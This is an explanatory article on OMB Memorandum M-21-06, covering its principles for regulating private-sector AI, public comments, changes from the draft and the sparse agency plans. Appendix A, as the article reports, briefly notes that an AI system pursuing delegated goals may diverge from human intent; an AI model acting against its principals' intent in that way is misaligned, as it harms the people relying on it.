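# OMB Memorandum M-21-06 on Regulating AI and the Agency Plans It Required

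## What was M-21-06, and what did it tell agencies to do?

M-21-06 is the Office of Management and Budget's *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications*, a sixteen-page memorandum on how US federal agencies should decide whether and how to regulate artificial intelligence (AI) in the private sector. Russell Vought, the office's director, signed it on 17 November 2020 and addressed it to the heads of all executive departments and agencies. He told them to avoid rules that needlessly hold back AI, to consider new regulation only after deciding it was necessary, and to judge an AI system against whatever it would replace. Agencies with regulatory powers also had to submit a plan by 17 May 2021.

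### The offices and the instrument

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) is part of the Executive Office of the President. It began in 1921 as the Bureau of the Budget and still prepares the president's annual budget proposal. It also oversees the executive agencies and, according to Riccard, Brass and Schwemle's *Office of Management and Budget (OMB)* (2023), helps to steer the president's policy agenda.

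The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) is the part of OMB that reviews draft regulations. Congress created it in 1980 to reduce federal paperwork, and the Reagan administration gave it the job of regulatory review a year later. Under Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in 1993, agencies send OIRA their "significant" rules, chiefly those with large economic effects and those that raise novel legal or policy issues. An agency generally needs OIRA's approval before it can go ahead with such a rule. Independent regulatory agencies, which Congress set up at some distance from presidential control, were outside this review until 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA)* (2025). Vought addressed his memo to them as well, although in 2020 their rules did not need OIRA's approval.

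The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), the Domestic Policy Council and the National Economic Council helped prepare the memo. Michael Kratsios, then US Chief Technology Officer, presented it as the United States "taking the lead to set the regulatory rules of the road", according to FedScoop's *'Avoid a precautionary approach' when regulating AI applications, OMB tells agencies*.

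An OMB memorandum is an instruction within the executive branch, not a statute or regulation, and it places no duties on companies. According to the federal Chief Information Officers Council's page *OMB Memoranda*, these documents give agencies instructions and implementation guidance, and OMB has rescinded some of them. In *Internal Administrative Law*, Metzger and Stack (2017) use the title phrase for the directives, guidance and structures, such as these memoranda, through which presidents control the executive branch and agencies control their own staff.

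M-21-06 has no sanction comparable to the one in two later OMB memos, from 2024 and 2025, on the government's own use of AI. Under those memos, an agency that fails to meet the minimum practices must stop using the AI system in question. Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, call the two memos "intermediate instruments" because they turn the principles of an executive order into requirements specific enough for agencies to follow and for OMB to check. M-21-06 set a deadline and a template for agency plans, but most of the rest of the memo consists of things that agencies "should" consider, and only "to the extent permitted by law".

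### From the order to the memo

President Trump ordered the memo in *Executive Order 13859* (EO 13859), "Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", which he signed on 11 February 2019. Most of the order concerns research funding, access to federal data, technical standards and training. Section 6 concerns regulation and sets out a sequence of steps.

The order gave OMB 180 days to issue a memorandum to the heads of all agencies. The memo had to inform agencies' regulatory and non-regulatory approaches to AI and consider ways to reduce barriers to its use, in both cases while protecting civil liberties, privacy and "American values". To help ensure public trust, the order required OMB to release a draft for public comment first. Within 180 days of the final memo, the heads of "implementing agencies" with regulatory authorities had to review those authorities and submit plans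 to achieve consistency with the memo. The co-chairs of the Select Committee on AI, an interagency body under the National Science and Technology Council, were to decide which agencies were implementing agencies.

The first 180-day deadline, for OMB's final memorandum, fell on about 10 August 2019. The same section gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) the same deadline for a plan on technical standards, and NIST's plan is dated 9 August. OMB released its draft on 7 January 2020, according to Brookings' *New White House AI principles reach beyond economic and security considerations*, and the final text on 17 November. That was about 15 months late, though Stanford researchers put the delay at 16 months in a report. The comment period cannot explain all of the delay, since the draft itself appeared five months after the final version was due.

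The deadline for the agency plans was counted from the date OMB issued the final memo. Because the memo was late, the plans were due four months into the next presidency.

### What the memo applied to

M-21-06 covered only AI developed and deployed outside the federal government, not an agency's own use of AI, such as sorting benefit claims.

For a definition OMB borrowed the one that Congress had enacted in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019. It has five limbs, and they are broad:

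- systems that perform tasks under varying and unpredictable circumstances without significant human oversight, or that learn from experience;
- systems that solve tasks requiring human-like perception, cognition, planning, learning, communication or physical action;
- systems that their makers intend to think or act like a human;
- sets of techniques, machine learning among them, for approximating a cognitive task;
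- systems that their makers intend to act rationally, such as software agents and robots.

OMB then focused the memo on "narrow" or "weak" AI, which learns to perform specialized tasks by extracting information from data. The January draft had gone further and expressly excluded "strong" or "general" AI. A general-purpose chatbot, which can draft a contract and then debug a program, fits the statutory definition more easily than it fits OMB's description of narrow AI. Friedler and Selbst show that OMB used the statutory definition again in 2024 and 2025, adding that no system is too simple to count as AI.

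Before setting out its principles, OMB gave agencies general directions. The best known is a warning against precautionary regulation, which holds a technology back until someone has shown it to be safe. OMB told agencies that they "must avoid" such an approach where it "holds AI systems to an impossibly high standard" and so denies society their benefits. In the same sentence, OMB acknowledged that narrowly tailored, evidence-based rules against specific and identifiable risks could help American companies compete. Agencies could still regulate AI, but the memo shifted the burden to them to identify the risk and provide the evidence.

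The passage on state law is shorter and more ambiguous. Agencies must consider how federal regulation would affect what state and local governments do or might do. OMB wrote that agencies could sometimes use their powers against "inconsistent, burdensome, and duplicative State laws" that stand in the way of a national market. Federal rules can override conflicting state ones (preemption), but only where Congress has given the agency that power, and a memo cannot expand it. The memo also says that where a uniform national standard is not essential, agencies should consider not regulating at all, which would leave regulation to the states.

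### The ten principles

OMB listed ten principles for agencies to consider. In order, they cover public trust in AI, public participation, scientific integrity and the quality of information, the assessment and management of risk, benefits and costs, flexibility, fairness (including non-discrimination), transparency and disclosure, safety and security, and coordination between agencies.

Many of the principles restate older regulatory doctrine, which OMB acknowledged, explaining that many AI applications raise no new issues. Just before the list, OMB says agencies should consider new regulation only after deciding that it is necessary. Brookings' *New White House guidance downplays important AI harms*, a commentary on the final text, reads the two together as a checklist that an agency must complete before making any new AI rule. That reading is a little stronger than the memo's wording,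 since the principles also apply to non-regulatory approaches and OMB asked agencies only to consider them. In practice, the difference may be small for agencies whose significant rules go through OIRA, because OIRA's reviewers could ask about each principle.

Four of the ten do most of the work.

**Risk assessment and management.** OMB said agencies need not mitigate every foreseeable risk. They should distinguish acceptable risks from those that threaten "unacceptable harm, or harm that has expected costs greater than expected benefits". OMB also told them to avoid hazard-based regulation where appropriate. A hazard is something that could cause harm, while risk also includes the likelihood and severity of that harm. OMB said agencies should disclose their risk evaluations and periodically revisit their assumptions.

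OMB ended the principle with a sentence, not in the draft, that any assessment should compare the risk of the AI application with the risk in the situation "that would obtain absent the AI application". If the application lessens the risk, "any relevant regulations presumably should permit that application". This is the closest the memo comes to a decision rule. OMB did not say what agencies should do if the application increases the risk. Presumably they go back to weighing costs against benefits, since a somewhat riskier system might still be much cheaper or reach many more people.

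**Benefits and costs.** OMB again relied on Executive Order 12866, which asks agencies to choose the approach with the greatest net benefits, counting environmental and health effects, distribution and equity as well as money. OMB said agencies should compare the benefits and costs of the AI with those of the system it would complement or replace, ask whether the AI will change the type of errors as well as their number, and consider how much risk society already tolerates in other existing systems. If there is no current system for comparison, agencies should evaluate the risks and costs of not using the AI.

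One step in this principle's reasoning is weak. OMB wrote that companies would presumably not invest heavily in AI unless it offered significant economic potential. That may be true, but an investment can be profitable without benefiting society, and the purpose of the analysis OMB asks for is to distinguish the two.

**Flexibility.** OMB preferred performance-based rules to design-based ones. A hypothetical performance-based rule for a lending model might cap its error rate and let the lender choose the method, while a design-based rule might require a certain kind of algorithm. OMB expected rigid technical specifications to be impractical in most cases, because AI would change faster than agencies could rewrite them. Because performance-based rules need someone to measure performance, OMB called targeted "conformity assessment" essential. This means testing, inspection or certification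 to establish that a product has the required characteristics. OMB also wanted rules to be technology neutral and not to disadvantage American companies against foreign ones.

**Disclosure and transparency.** OMB said that non-experts should be able to understand how an AI application works, and that technical experts should be able to understand how it reached a given decision. Disclosure might include telling people when AI is in use, but OMB set no general duty to disclose. The appropriate amount depends on the possible harms and their size, the technical state of the art, and the application's benefits. Those harms include any that arise when someone exploits the disclosed information. Before adding requirements, agencies should check whether existing law is sufficient. Elsewhere, OMB conceded that because interpretable AI is difficult to build, agencies could be unable to ensure the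 transparency people need to understand AI decisions.

The fairness principle uses the same comparative method. Agencies should ask whether an application produces discriminatory outcomes and whether it discriminates less than the existing process.

### Alternatives to a rule

If an agency concluded that existing regulations were enough, or that the benefits of a new one would not justify its costs, it could do nothing or use one of four non-regulatory approaches.

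The first is sector-specific guidance, which can take the form of policy statements, testing and deployment frameworks, or playbooks drawn up with industry. It is especially relevant where uncertainty about the law is holding a product back. Pilot programs go further because the agency uses its existing powers to waive a rule or offer a safe harbor, so that a company can try out an application without facing penalties under that rule. The agency can collect data during the pilot. OMB expected such data to inform later rulemaking, so a pilot can lead to regulation as well as substitute for it.

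Voluntary consensus standards are technical standards that companies and other stakeholders agree on among themselves. OMB said agencies "must" give these standards preference, in line with an older OMB circular, and must make sure that relying on them does not entrench incumbents or keep new firms out. The second condition addresses the worry that large firms tend to be the ones with staff to spare for standards committees. Voluntary frameworks, the last of the four, include datasets, tools, credentials and risk management guidelines. OMB told agencies to check which existing frameworks for safety, cybersecurity and privacy would work before developing new ones.

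A separate part of the memo lists ways agencies can make AI easier to adopt without rulemaking: opening up federal data and models, explaining benefits and risks to the public, taking part in standards work, and cooperating with foreign regulators.

### Appendix A and its tiers

Appendix A sets out the technical steps for an agency that still wants a rule. The agency first describes the problem, which might be a market failure (such as buyers being unable to tell a good product from a bad one), a threat to privacy or civil liberties, or unlawful discrimination. It then identifies several possible approaches and estimates the benefits and costs of each, in physical units such as accidents avoided and, where possible, in dollars. It should consult the public during the formal comment period and also, as far as feasible, before it proposes the rule.

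The appendix also briefly describes what is new about AI risk. OMB wrote that when people delegate decisions to an AI system, the system's pursuit of its defined goals "may diverge from the underlying or original human intent". OMB considered existing approaches to risk still relevant, because delegating to people has some of the same problems, but said AI may place new demands on those approaches.

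To manage risk, agencies should adopt a tiered approach, in which the degree of risk and the consequences of success and failure determine how strict the response is. For lower risks OMB suggested lighter measures, such as information disclosure or consumer education, and not regulating is always an option. For higher risks the agency should consider:

- the effect on individuals and the environment in which the system will run;
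- whether back-up systems are necessary or available;
- what means of control exist when the AI errs or fails;
- how people can detect and remedy those errors and failures.

OMB did not set thresholds or fix the number of tiers, so each agency had to decide both for itself. This flexibility suits a document that covers every sector, but two agencies could treat similar systems differently, despite OMB's call for consistency across sectors.

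### A worked example

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a company wants to sell software that reads scans for a disease. In every 10,000 scans, 500 show the disease. Doctors reading without the software miss some of these cases and raise some false alarms. The company could offer either of two versions of the software.

| | Missed cases | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 100 | 300 |
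| Version A | 60 | 240 |
| Version B | 60 | 700 |

The agency first asks whether its existing rules cover the software. If they do, it may not need new rules. If there is a gap, it has to state the problem, which here is that a wrong reading harms patients who cannot judge the software for themselves.

Under the memo, the baseline for judging version A is the 100 sick people that doctors already miss in every 10,000 scans. Version A misses 60. A precautionary regulator might refuse it because of those 60 misses, or demand no more than 10, but refusing it would leave 40 more people undiagnosed and 60 more with a false alarm. Because version A does better on both kinds of error, the presumption applies and the rules should permit it.

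Version B is harder to judge because it makes more errors than the doctors, 760 against 400, but misses fewer cases, 60 against 100. Suppose a missed case does *w* times as much harm as a false alarm. The total harm is then 100*w* + 300 with doctors alone and 60*w* + 700 with version B, and the two are equal at *w* = 10. Version B therefore lessens the risk and gains the presumption only if a missed case is more than ten times as bad as a false alarm. OMB supplied no value for *w*, so the agency would have to choose one through its benefit-cost analysis.

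Even version A has only a presumption in its favor. Its misses might fall overall but rise among older patients, for example, which the agency would notice when applying the principles on costs and fairness. Doctors might perform worse than expected once they rely on the software. If a better method were about to arrive anyway, the baseline would no longer be doctors alone. And if a statute required the maker to prove its product safe before selling it, the statute would prevail over the memo.

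Suppose the agency permits version A. It probably belongs in a higher tier because a missed diagnosis can kill, and the agency could still oversee its use. The agency could run a pilot in a few hospitals and collect data on errors. If it then decided on a rule, the flexibility principle would favor a limit on missed cases, which independent testers could check, without requiring a particular type of model. The agency could also have hospitals tell patients that software had read their scans, and have a doctor review the doubtful ones.

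## What did commenters and critics say, and what changed from the draft?

OMB's first published draft did not contain the presumption that helps version A in the example above. The White House released the draft on 7 January 2020 at CES, the consumer electronics show, in what the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2020) called a "highly orchestrated policy announcement". The formal comment period opened on 13 January, when OMB's *Request for Comments on a Draft Memorandum* (2020) appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and closed on 13 March. Covington's *White House Issues 10 Principles for Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2020) reports this period as 60 days, but commenters had 66 days from the draft's release.

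OMB committed to posting every comment, unredacted, on Regulations.gov. In the body of the final memo, issued ten months after the notice that opened the comment period, OMB did not discuss the comments or say how many it had received. Readers can compare the submissions with the draft and final texts to see where they agree, but OMB did not explain which comments, if any, led it to change the draft.

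### What the commenters asked for

Business groups liked the draft and mostly wanted OMB to tighten it. Bradley (2020), writing as policy chief of the US Chamber of Commerce, endorsed the approach but asked for many changes. Bradley wanted agencies to "articulate a clear public policy need" before considering more rules, and to make any new rules technology neutral, which roughly means that the same rule applies to a job whether a person, a spreadsheet or a neural network does it. The Chamber also wanted the memo to cover independent regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which Bradley thought the draft left out. Bradley warned agencies against extending the disparate impact standard, under which a practice with unequal effects can count as discrimination without proof of intent.

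The Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large US employers, proposed that an agency should regulate only if there is a market failure or other compelling need for government to step in, and nothing less intrusive than regulation could meet that need. CCIA (2020), the Computer & Communications Industry Association, asked for technology-neutral rules aimed at outcomes, not technical practices. The American Bankers Association supported OMB's reliance on principles.

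Google (2020) wanted agencies to weigh the risk of using an AI application against the risk of not using it. Its example was wind turbine inspection, where a drone with AI software can replace a person working hundreds of feet up. An agency that considered only what might go wrong with the drone would miss the accidents it prevents. Google also asked for longer comment periods, consultation from the earliest stage, experiments such as "citizen juries", and enough in-house technical expertise, all of which would take agencies time and money.

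Human rights and privacy groups wanted duties that the draft did not contain. Amnesty International's *Comment on Proposed Artificial Intelligence Regulations* (2020) called for a human rights impact assessment within any risk assessment, regular audits, a right to a remedy for people whom AI harms, and a way to appeal automated decisions. Amnesty cited a simulation in which the Human Rights Data Analysis Group ran its own replica of a predictive policing program on crime data from Oakland. The data already showed more crime in areas with more black residents, so the program sent more officers there. They made more arrests, which went back into the program as new data. A single assessment before deployment could easily miss this feedback loop, which is a good argument for regular audits.

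The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2020) asked OMB to also cover the government's own AI. It asked for a transparency requirement and for bans on secret profiling and "unitary scoring", which means giving each person a single general-purpose score.

The Cyberlaw Clinic (2020) and researchers from the Berkman Klein Center, both at Harvard, argued that regulation and innovation "are not mutually exclusive". Their comment also examined OMB's reliance on cost-benefit analysis and responded to the principles in detail.

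### What OMB changed

**General AI.** The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) had excluded "strong" or "general" AI from the draft's scope, meaning AI that might be conscious, could match or outdo a person across many domains, or could improve its own general cognitive abilities. By November OMB had removed the exclusion, but it still focused the memo on narrow AI and added no guidance for more general systems. None of the commenters above had asked for the removal, and Amnesty had accepted the limit to narrow AI. Because the memo consists largely of reasons for regulators to hold back, removing the exclusion weakened, at least on paper, an agency's case that this restraint did not apply to general AI.

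**When to regulate.** OMB's draft warned agencies against a precautionary approach that held AI to an impossibly high standard. The final text first conceded the value of narrow, evidence-based rules, which is close to what the Harvard researchers had argued. It then added another objection to precaution, that it could undermine America's position as the global leader in AI.

OMB also qualified its advice on not issuing new regulations, changing "may be appropriate" in the January draft to "may be appropriate in some cases" in the final memo. It also gave agencies new reasons to regulate. A rule that reduces accidents can raise public trust and so help an industry grow, and agencies may need rules to protect people's reasonable expectations of privacy and their ability to make informed decisions.

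By contrast, OMB now wanted agencies that propose to regulate AI to articulate "a clear public policy need", a phrase it used in both the third principle and Appendix A. The phrase also appears in Bradley's comment.

Google and Bradley both asked agencies to consider "risk substitution", the risks that an AI application removes as well as those it brings. OMB's draft already included a version of this in the principle on benefits and costs and in Appendix A. In the final memo, OMB drew a new conclusion from it that neither Google nor Bradley had asked for, that rules should presumably permit an application that lessens existing risk.

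OMB's draft listed "autonomy" among the interests that AI could put at risk. The final memo replaced it with "personal choice" and added public health, safety and security to the list. OMB also removed the word from the transparency principle, changing "could increase human autonomy" to "could improve or assist human decision-making". It gave no reason for dropping the word. Personal choice is arguably narrower than autonomy, since a borrower may be free to accept or refuse a loan but have no say in how the lender's model scored the application. However, the new passage on informed decisions preserves part of the idea, and "autonomy" is an awkward word in a document about AI because engineers also use it for machines that run without supervision.

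**Transparency.** OMB added separate aims for non-experts and technical experts. Bradley had made the same distinction, asking for "understandability" for non-technical people and "interpretability" for experts. OMB also wrote that disclosures "may be required" to preserve people's ability to make informed decisions, which meets a small part of EPIC's request.

**Training data.** OMB moved away from the comments on data quality by cutting two passages from the draft. One said that training data "must be of sufficient quality for the intended use", and the other named data quality among the factors that can alter an application's risks and benefits. Bradley had asked for a definition of sufficient quality, the Business Roundtable wanted assessments of whether training data are fit for purpose, and Google wanted agencies to invest in the quality of the datasets they release, but none of them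 had asked OMB to drop the subject.

The remaining text sets a broader standard for information that influences public policy or private decisions. A new footnote cites the Information Quality Act, which governs information that agencies disseminate. The Business Roundtable had asked for a reference to that act. The deleted sentences would have been more useful to a regulator worried about a problem like the Oakland loop, which comes from the data.

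**Competition.** OMB had warned in Appendix A of the draft that companies could deploy AI in ways that favor incumbents. Bradley expressed "strong concern" about the warning, arguing that AI could just as well increase competition and that such questions belong to the Justice Department and the FTC. OMB kept the warning and added two about the agencies' own conduct: unnecessarily precautionary rules could have anticompetitive effects, and agencies that rely on private-sector work such as voluntary standards must not help entrench incumbents. The Business Roundtable had similarly asked for a check on whether sector-specific rules would harm competition.

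The final memorandum added voluntary frameworks as a fourth non-regulatory approach. Bradley had suggested that regulators consider adopting future risk management frameworks from bodies such as NIST, and OMB mentioned risk management frameworks as one thing agencies might develop with stakeholders.

The table sets out some smaller edits.

| Draft | Final | Related request |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no mention of independent regulatory agencies | Expressly includes them | Bradley |
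| Agencies "should" give the public ample opportunities to participate | Agencies "must" do so | Google |
| Methods for "guaranteeing" systemic resilience | Methods for "providing" it | Bradley; Business Roundtable |
| Flexible rules that can adapt to rapid change | Flexible rules that are technology neutral and impose no mandates that would harm innovation | Bradley; CCIA |
| Disclosure depends partly on potential harms | Those harms include the exploitation of disclosed information | Business Roundtable |
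| "Consistent" approaches with foreign regulators | "Compatible" approaches, with fewer unnecessary divergences | Bradley; Business Roundtable |
| Communication that gives the public "appropriate trust" in AI | Communication that "promotes public trust" | None of those above |

The last edit is easy to overlook, but its wording leans toward reassurance. Appropriate trust depends on how well a system works, so an agency can sometimes promote it by telling people to trust a product less. OMB still wanted agencies to communicate risks as well as benefits.

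Amnesty and EPIC got little of what they wanted. OMB did not add a human rights impact assessment, an audit requirement, a right of appeal or a ban on secret profiling, and the memo still excluded the government's own use of AI. The White House addressed government use separately in an executive order of 3 December 2020, which set timelines for cataloging AI applications, according to Brookings' *6 developments that will define AI governance in 2021*.

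OMB also did not act on some business requests. It did not define when a uniform national standard is "essential", which Bradley had asked it to do, and it did not adopt the Chamber's warning about disparate impact.

The changes most closely match the wording of comments from the Chamber and the Business Roundtable. The matches show agreement, and perhaps influence, but they don't prove that either group caused an edit. Other commenters or officials in other agencies may have proposed the same words, and a careful drafter might have made some of the changes unprompted.

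### Did OMB downplay the harms of AI?

Brookings published its critique of the final memo in December 2020. It first praised OMB for treating private-sector AI separately from the government's own, preferring rules for particular sectors and applications over sweeping ones, suggesting stronger protections where the risks are higher, and having agencies work with standards bodies.

The complaint was that OMB devoted one section to non-regulatory approaches and another to reducing barriers to AI, but gave no comparably broad account of the harms. Brookings objected in particular to the remark that many AI applications "do not necessarily raise novel issues". It accepted that this was partly true, but argued that many other applications do. AI can make discrimination systematic, shift power away from consumers and front-line employees, and enable large-scale corporate surveillance. It can also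 make decisions harder to understand, which may leave people with less legal recourse when a decision harms them.

Brookings then listed work that agencies had to do. The Food and Drug Administration was considering how to keep AI-enhanced medical devices safe while letting makers update them with new data. The Department of Labor and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission would have to look at algorithms used in pay, workplace safety and hiring, and the Department of Transportation needed new safety rules for autonomous vehicles. Brookings worried that OIRA would hinder this work. Many AI rules would need OIRA review because they raised novel legal or policy issues, and its small staff might lack the expertise to judge them. Depending on how OIRA read the memo, the principles could become a new compliance burden.

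Supporters of regulatory restraint commented on the draft in March. CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, argued that regulators should first ask whether a technology raises issues that existing rules cannot handle, and that if it does not, "we need not reinvent the wheel". American Action Forum's *Comments regarding "Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications"* (2020) argued for "soft law", meaning guidance, standards and other measures short of binding rules. *OMB's AI Guidance Embodies Wise Tech Governance* (Thierer, 2020), a comment from the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, praised the draft.

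Google made the argument most sharply when it suggested that needlessly holding AI back where people urgently need it might be among the technology's biggest risks. Regulators have a well-known reason to overlook that risk, since the victims of a dangerous product they approve will complain, but the people a delayed product would have helped may never find out. OMB sensibly corrects for this by insisting on a comparison with the status quo.

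In the memo, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) addressed harms related to privacy, discrimination and systems that depart from human intent. In November it added that AI "may present new demands on existing risk frameworks". This addition fits poorly with its remark about novel issues and brings OMB closer to Brookings' position. The rules Brookings wanted for medical devices and hiring also address specific, identifiable risks, and OMB had conceded that this kind of regulation could help American companies. The law firm Wiley, in *New Guidance on AI Regulations as Federal Agencies Plan Transition*, called the approach "relatively light touch" but thought the guidance pointed to areas where more regulation might follow.

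Brookings's criticism of what OMB told agencies to look for is better supported. In Appendix A, OMB quoted an older executive order that has agencies review existing rules and "modify, streamline, expand, or repeal" them. OMB then discussed how such reviews could remove barriers to AI through deregulation, but not how they could expand rules that had proved too weak. It also required agencies to report regulatory barriers to AI but not gaps in protection, so an official following its instructions would more readily find rules to loosen than rules to write.

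Schruers's question is fair, but the answer depends on whether existing rules still work when an algorithm makes the decision. As a counterexample, Brookings cited a rule on disparate impact that the Department of Housing and Urban Development had finalized. In Brookings' view, the rule made it impossible for plaintiffs to prove that an algorithm had discriminated against them. If that is right, a law against housing discrimination was still in force but was of little use to these plaintiffs.

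The comparison with the status quo also works better for harms like missed diagnoses, which both doctors and software cause, than for harms that arise when one system is used widely. If thousands of employers adopt the same hiring tool, and it wrongly rejects slightly fewer people than human managers did, the tool reduces risk by that measure and gains OMB's presumption. But an applicant whom one manager wrongly rejected could get a fresh hearing at the next firm, whereas the same tool may make the same mistake at every firm, leaving some people much worse off even though the average has improved.

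Agencies could raise this issue because OMB told them to ask whether AI would change the type of errors and to consider distributional effects. An agency would still have to gather the evidence and overcome a presumption in favor of the tool.

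## What were the agency plans, and which agencies published one?

The plans under EO 13859 were a way for agencies to find out which AI systems they had the power to regulate before weighing the merits of any particular system. In Stanford HAI's *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy* (2022), Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho looked for those plans a year and a half after they were due. From a list of 41 agencies, they found five plans, and one of those five agencies wrote only that it had nothing to report.

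### The five parts of the template

In Appendix B of the final memo, OMB (2020) gave agencies a two-page form with five headings and a blank table under each. OMB called the completed form a plan, but the first four parts list things that already exist, and only the fifth concerns the future. OMB did not ask agencies to explain how they would bring their existing rules into line with the ten principles, which is what "consistency" with the memo seems to mean.

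In the first part, agencies had to list any statutes that direct or authorize them to issue regulations "specifically on the development and use of AI applications". This requirement is narrow because most regulators get their powers from laws about a product or practice, such as medical devices or lending, whatever technology is involved. A regulator that can punish discriminatory lending can do so when a model makes the decision, even if it has no statute specifically on AI. President Trump's order was broader, since it told agencies to review their authorities "relevant to" AI. An agency could therefore find many relevant authorities in that review and still correctly enter "none" on OMB's form.

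In the second part, agencies listed the information they were already collecting from companies about AI. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, an agency generally needs OMB's approval before it puts the same questions to ten or more people or firms, and OMB gives each approved collection a control number. OMB asked for the title and control number of every collection directly related to private-sector AI, along with any legal limits on using or sharing the data, which might protect trade secrets, health records or law enforcement files. OMB had already approved all these collections, so it would have learned only which of them concerned AI.

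The third part, "AI use case priorities", is broader than the first. Agencies were to name AI applications that fall within their regulatory authorities, so a lending regulator that left part one blank could still list credit models in part three. OMB referred to "high-priority" applications in the body of the memo, but the form has no column for ranking them.

Part four covers barriers, meaning existing processes, policies or regulations that "inhibit development or commercialization" of AI. OMB expected agencies to consult stakeholders before completing parts three and four. The table has a column for describing each barrier but none for the reason it exists, so a completed entry might not show OMB whether a rule is worth keeping.

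The last part covers regulatory actions that the agency has planned or is considering and, "to the extent possible", how the agency took account of the memo's principles. OMB only "requests" this part, whereas a plan "must" cover the other four subjects.

For the scan-reading software in the earlier example, the regulator might list the law on medical devices in part one (interpreting "specifically" broadly), the application form that software makers fill in under part two, and scan readers as a use case in part three. If makers had complained about needing fresh approval each time they retrained a model, the regulator would list that requirement in part four and any proposal to relax it in part five. With a plan from every regulator, a reader could also have spotted overlaps and gaps, such as two agencies claiming hospital software and none claiming hiring tools.

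### The deadline and the duty to publish

OMB told agencies to email their plans to OIRA by Monday, 17 May 2021. It probably chose that date because the 180 days that the order allowed ended on a Sunday.

EO 13859 required agencies only to submit their plans to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). OMB's January 2020 draft memo had nearly the same plan form as the final version and the same 180-day deadline, but it did not require agencies to publish their plans. OMB added that requirement in the final memo, writing that agencies "must" post their plans on the guidance page of their websites, or make them accessible from it, to inform the public of "each agency's planned and implemented activities".

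An agency that emailed its plan to OIRA on time but never posted it would therefore have complied with the president's order but not with OMB's memo. Outsiders could not easily tell that agency from one that did nothing, because OMB did not commit to publishing the plans itself or naming the agencies that had sent one.

### The Stanford search

Lawrence, Cui and Ho worked with Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) and RegLab, which has worked with government agencies on machine learning. They looked beyond the plans to check how far the government had carried out two executive orders, EO 13859 and a later one on its own use of AI, and the AI in Government Act of 2020. They separately examined agencies' inventories of the AI they use.

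Researchers searched for plans from 41 agencies, using four search methods and a cut-off of 23 November 2022. They found plans from five agencies and none from the other 36 (88 percent). The five were the Departments of Energy, Health and Human Services (HHS) and Veterans Affairs (VA), the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and the US Agency for International Development (USAID).

| Group | Agencies examined | Plans found | Share |
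|---|---|---|---|
| Cabinet departments | 15 | 3 (Energy, HHS, VA) | 20% |
| Independent regulatory agencies | 19 | 0 | 0% |
| Others | 7 | 2 (EPA, USAID) | 29% |
| All | 41 | 5 | 12% |

Some of the 41 may not have been required to submit a plan. Two of the seven "others" are OMB and OSTP. It seems unlikely that OMB had to send a plan to itself, or that OSTP had to submit one, since it is not a regulator in any ordinary sense. Excluding both hardly changes the result, with 34 of 39 plans missing, or 87 percent.

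The nineteen independent regulators affect the count much more. OMB addressed the memo to them, but that did not make them implementing agencies. The co-chairs of the Select Committee on AI chose the implementing agencies, and their list is missing from the public record. If they designated none of the nineteen, and OMB and OSTP are also excluded, the count would be five plans from twenty agencies, so three quarters would still be missing. The missing share could be even lower if the co-chairs also left out some Cabinet departments.

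The order applied to implementing agencies with regulatory authority of any kind, such as over pesticides. Those with no authority over AI still had to submit a form to OMB with "none" as the answer, and EPA and the Department of Energy published more or less that.

A more serious limit is that the researchers could count only the plans they could find. They would have counted a plan as missing if the agency sent it privately to OIRA, took it down before the search, or posted it after the cut-off. They could also have missed a plan posted somewhere unexpected. There is some reason to trust their search, because they found EPA's plan, a Word file linked from the agency's *Summary of Executive Order 13859*, and the Department of Energy's response, which was laid out like a newsroom item.

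The evidence therefore supports saying that the missing plans were "not found in public", but not that they were "never filed". In its summary of the study, Stanford HAI describes the 88 percent as agencies that "have failed to provide AI plans". It is more careful about the overall result, reporting that less than 40 percent of all the requirements "could be publicly verified as having been implemented". It also refers to requirements that "the President or Congress deemed necessary for public disclosure", but OMB added the duty to publish these plans.

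An agency that was required to produce a plan and had not posted one after eighteen months had still violated the memo, even if it had sent OIRA a copy.

Dobbs-Allsopp, Shaw and colleagues (2024) put the point more strongly than the Stanford researchers in *How Agencies Can Deploy Existing Statutory Authorities To Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the Center for American Progress (a progressive think tank) and the policy group Governing for Impact. They first write that HHS apparently "was the only agency to respond in detail", and a few pages later that only HHS complied. The first statement is fair, but the second is too strong, since EPA answered all five parts and "none" is a permissible answer.

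An agency that did not publish a plan was not necessarily ignoring AI. The Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Commerce are not among the five agencies that published one. Yet Dobbs-Allsopp and colleagues credit the Commission with leading the way among agencies that were considering how to apply their existing powers to AI, and they describe the Department of Commerce as actively using its own.

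### The five plans

The shortest response is the Department of Energy's *M-21-06* (2021), which the department posted on 15 August 2021, ninety days after the deadline. The department wrote that it "has no information in response" to the memo, and did not go through the five parts. It does regulate, for example by setting efficiency standards for appliances, though plausibly none of its powers specifically concerned AI. Because the response is a single sentence, readers cannot tell whether the department searched its statutes, collections and rules and found nothing, or did not search.

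USAID identified no authority to regulate AI, which is unsurprising because its main work was distributing foreign aid, not regulating American companies. It is odd that USAID published a plan when no financial regulator did.

EPA (2021) filled in the whole form. It wrote that it had "no explicit statutory authority" to regulate the development and use of AI, and no information collections on private-sector AI. It had identified no AI applications outside the government within its authority and no barriers, and it was not preparing any AI rules. It promised to continue its outreach to stakeholders about barriers, but did not report what any of them had told it so far.

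Even so, most of the document falls under part three, where EPA went on to describe its own research. Its toxicology center had done AI-related work and supported networks of people from more than 50 organizations who wanted to use computational methods to judge chemical safety. A National Academies committee was going to advise EPA on what science, including AI, it should prepare for over the next 10 to 20 years. EPA had also taken part in a 2020 webinar on using predictive analytics to decide where to send environmental inspectors. The speakers came from two institutions, one of which was RegLab, the Stanford lab that later helped search for the plans.

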